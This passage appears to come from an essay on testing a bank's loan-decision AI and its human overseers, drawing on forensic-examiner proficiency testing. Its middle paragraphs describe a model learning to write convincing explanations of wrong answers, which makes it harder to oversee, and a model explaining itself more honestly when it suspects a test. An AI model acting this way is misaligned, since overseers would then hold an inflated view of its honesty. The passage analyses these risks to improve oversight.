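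Models also change much faster than examiners. In 2016, PCAST could still rely on a fingerprint study from 2011, but a developer who updates a model every month would replace it before the bank's six-week test finished. *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, by the forensic researcher Osborne, lists model updates among the risks that laboratories' quality checks must now cover.

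After an update, the bank can quickly measure the new model's accuracy by running it on old files, but it won't learn how easily officers can spot the remaining errors. If the new model makes half as many errors but officers accept 60% of them instead of 30%, just as many errors get through. This could happen even if the explanations don't change, because, as Osborne warns, people may stop looking closely at a tool that keeps appearing to be right. The bank would do better to keep test cases in the queue permanently and pool results across versions only while the acceptance rates stay stable.

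An examiner gets little feedback on which parts of the testimony persuaded a jury, but developers can train a model on huge numbers of human ratings. If raters approve convincing explanations of wrong answers, training will make such explanations more common. Suppose training raised officers' acceptance from 90% to 95% for right answers and from 30% to 60% for wrong ones. Officers would approve 915 of every 1,000 answers instead of 840, which a manager might take for progress. But they would also accept twice as many wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall to about 1.6. The bank should therefore keep its test cases and officers' verdicts away from anyone who trains the model, or the model could learn to do well on the test without becoming any easier to oversee.

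Some of Houston's examiners recognised mock cases, and AI models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be taking a test. If a model explains itself more honestly when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how honest its explanations usually are. The bank could avoid this by using decisions and explanations that the model produced for real applicants, and waiting to see who repaid. That would take years, and by then the bank will probably have replaced the model. Old applications in the ordinary format are a reasonable compromise, because they give the model few clues that it is being tested.

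### What a model allows that an examiner doesn't

A bank can run a model overnight on thousands of versions of one application, each with a single detail changed, without earlier runs affecting later ones. No laboratory can test a fingerprint examiner this way, because the examiner would remember earlier attempts. The bank could run the earlier postcode check on 3,000 applications. If no decision changed, it could be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of such decisions depend on the postcode. If 60 changed, it could check how many of the explanations for those decisions mentioned the postcode. It would also need to rerun some applications unchanged, to see how many decisions change by chance.

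Reruns also partly resolve the dispute over glass boxes. A defendant who can't interpret a risk score could ask the court to have it recalculated without the burglary. If the score dropped sharply, the defendant would know the burglary mattered, even if nobody could explain the rest of the calculation. A glass box would still be better for finding an error the defendant hadn't thought of. The defendant would also need access to the system, which courts have sometimes refused. Garrett and Rudin describe a Pennsylvania appeals court that refused to let independent scientists review DNA software because it was proprietary.

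The bank can't rerun its officers as it can the model, because they remember files and get tired. It could test the model on thousands of altered applications in one night and still need six weeks to learn how officers respond to the model's explanations. AI overseers would be much faster to test, but they are poor stand-ins for the officers, because explanations have pushed different AI judges in opposite directions.
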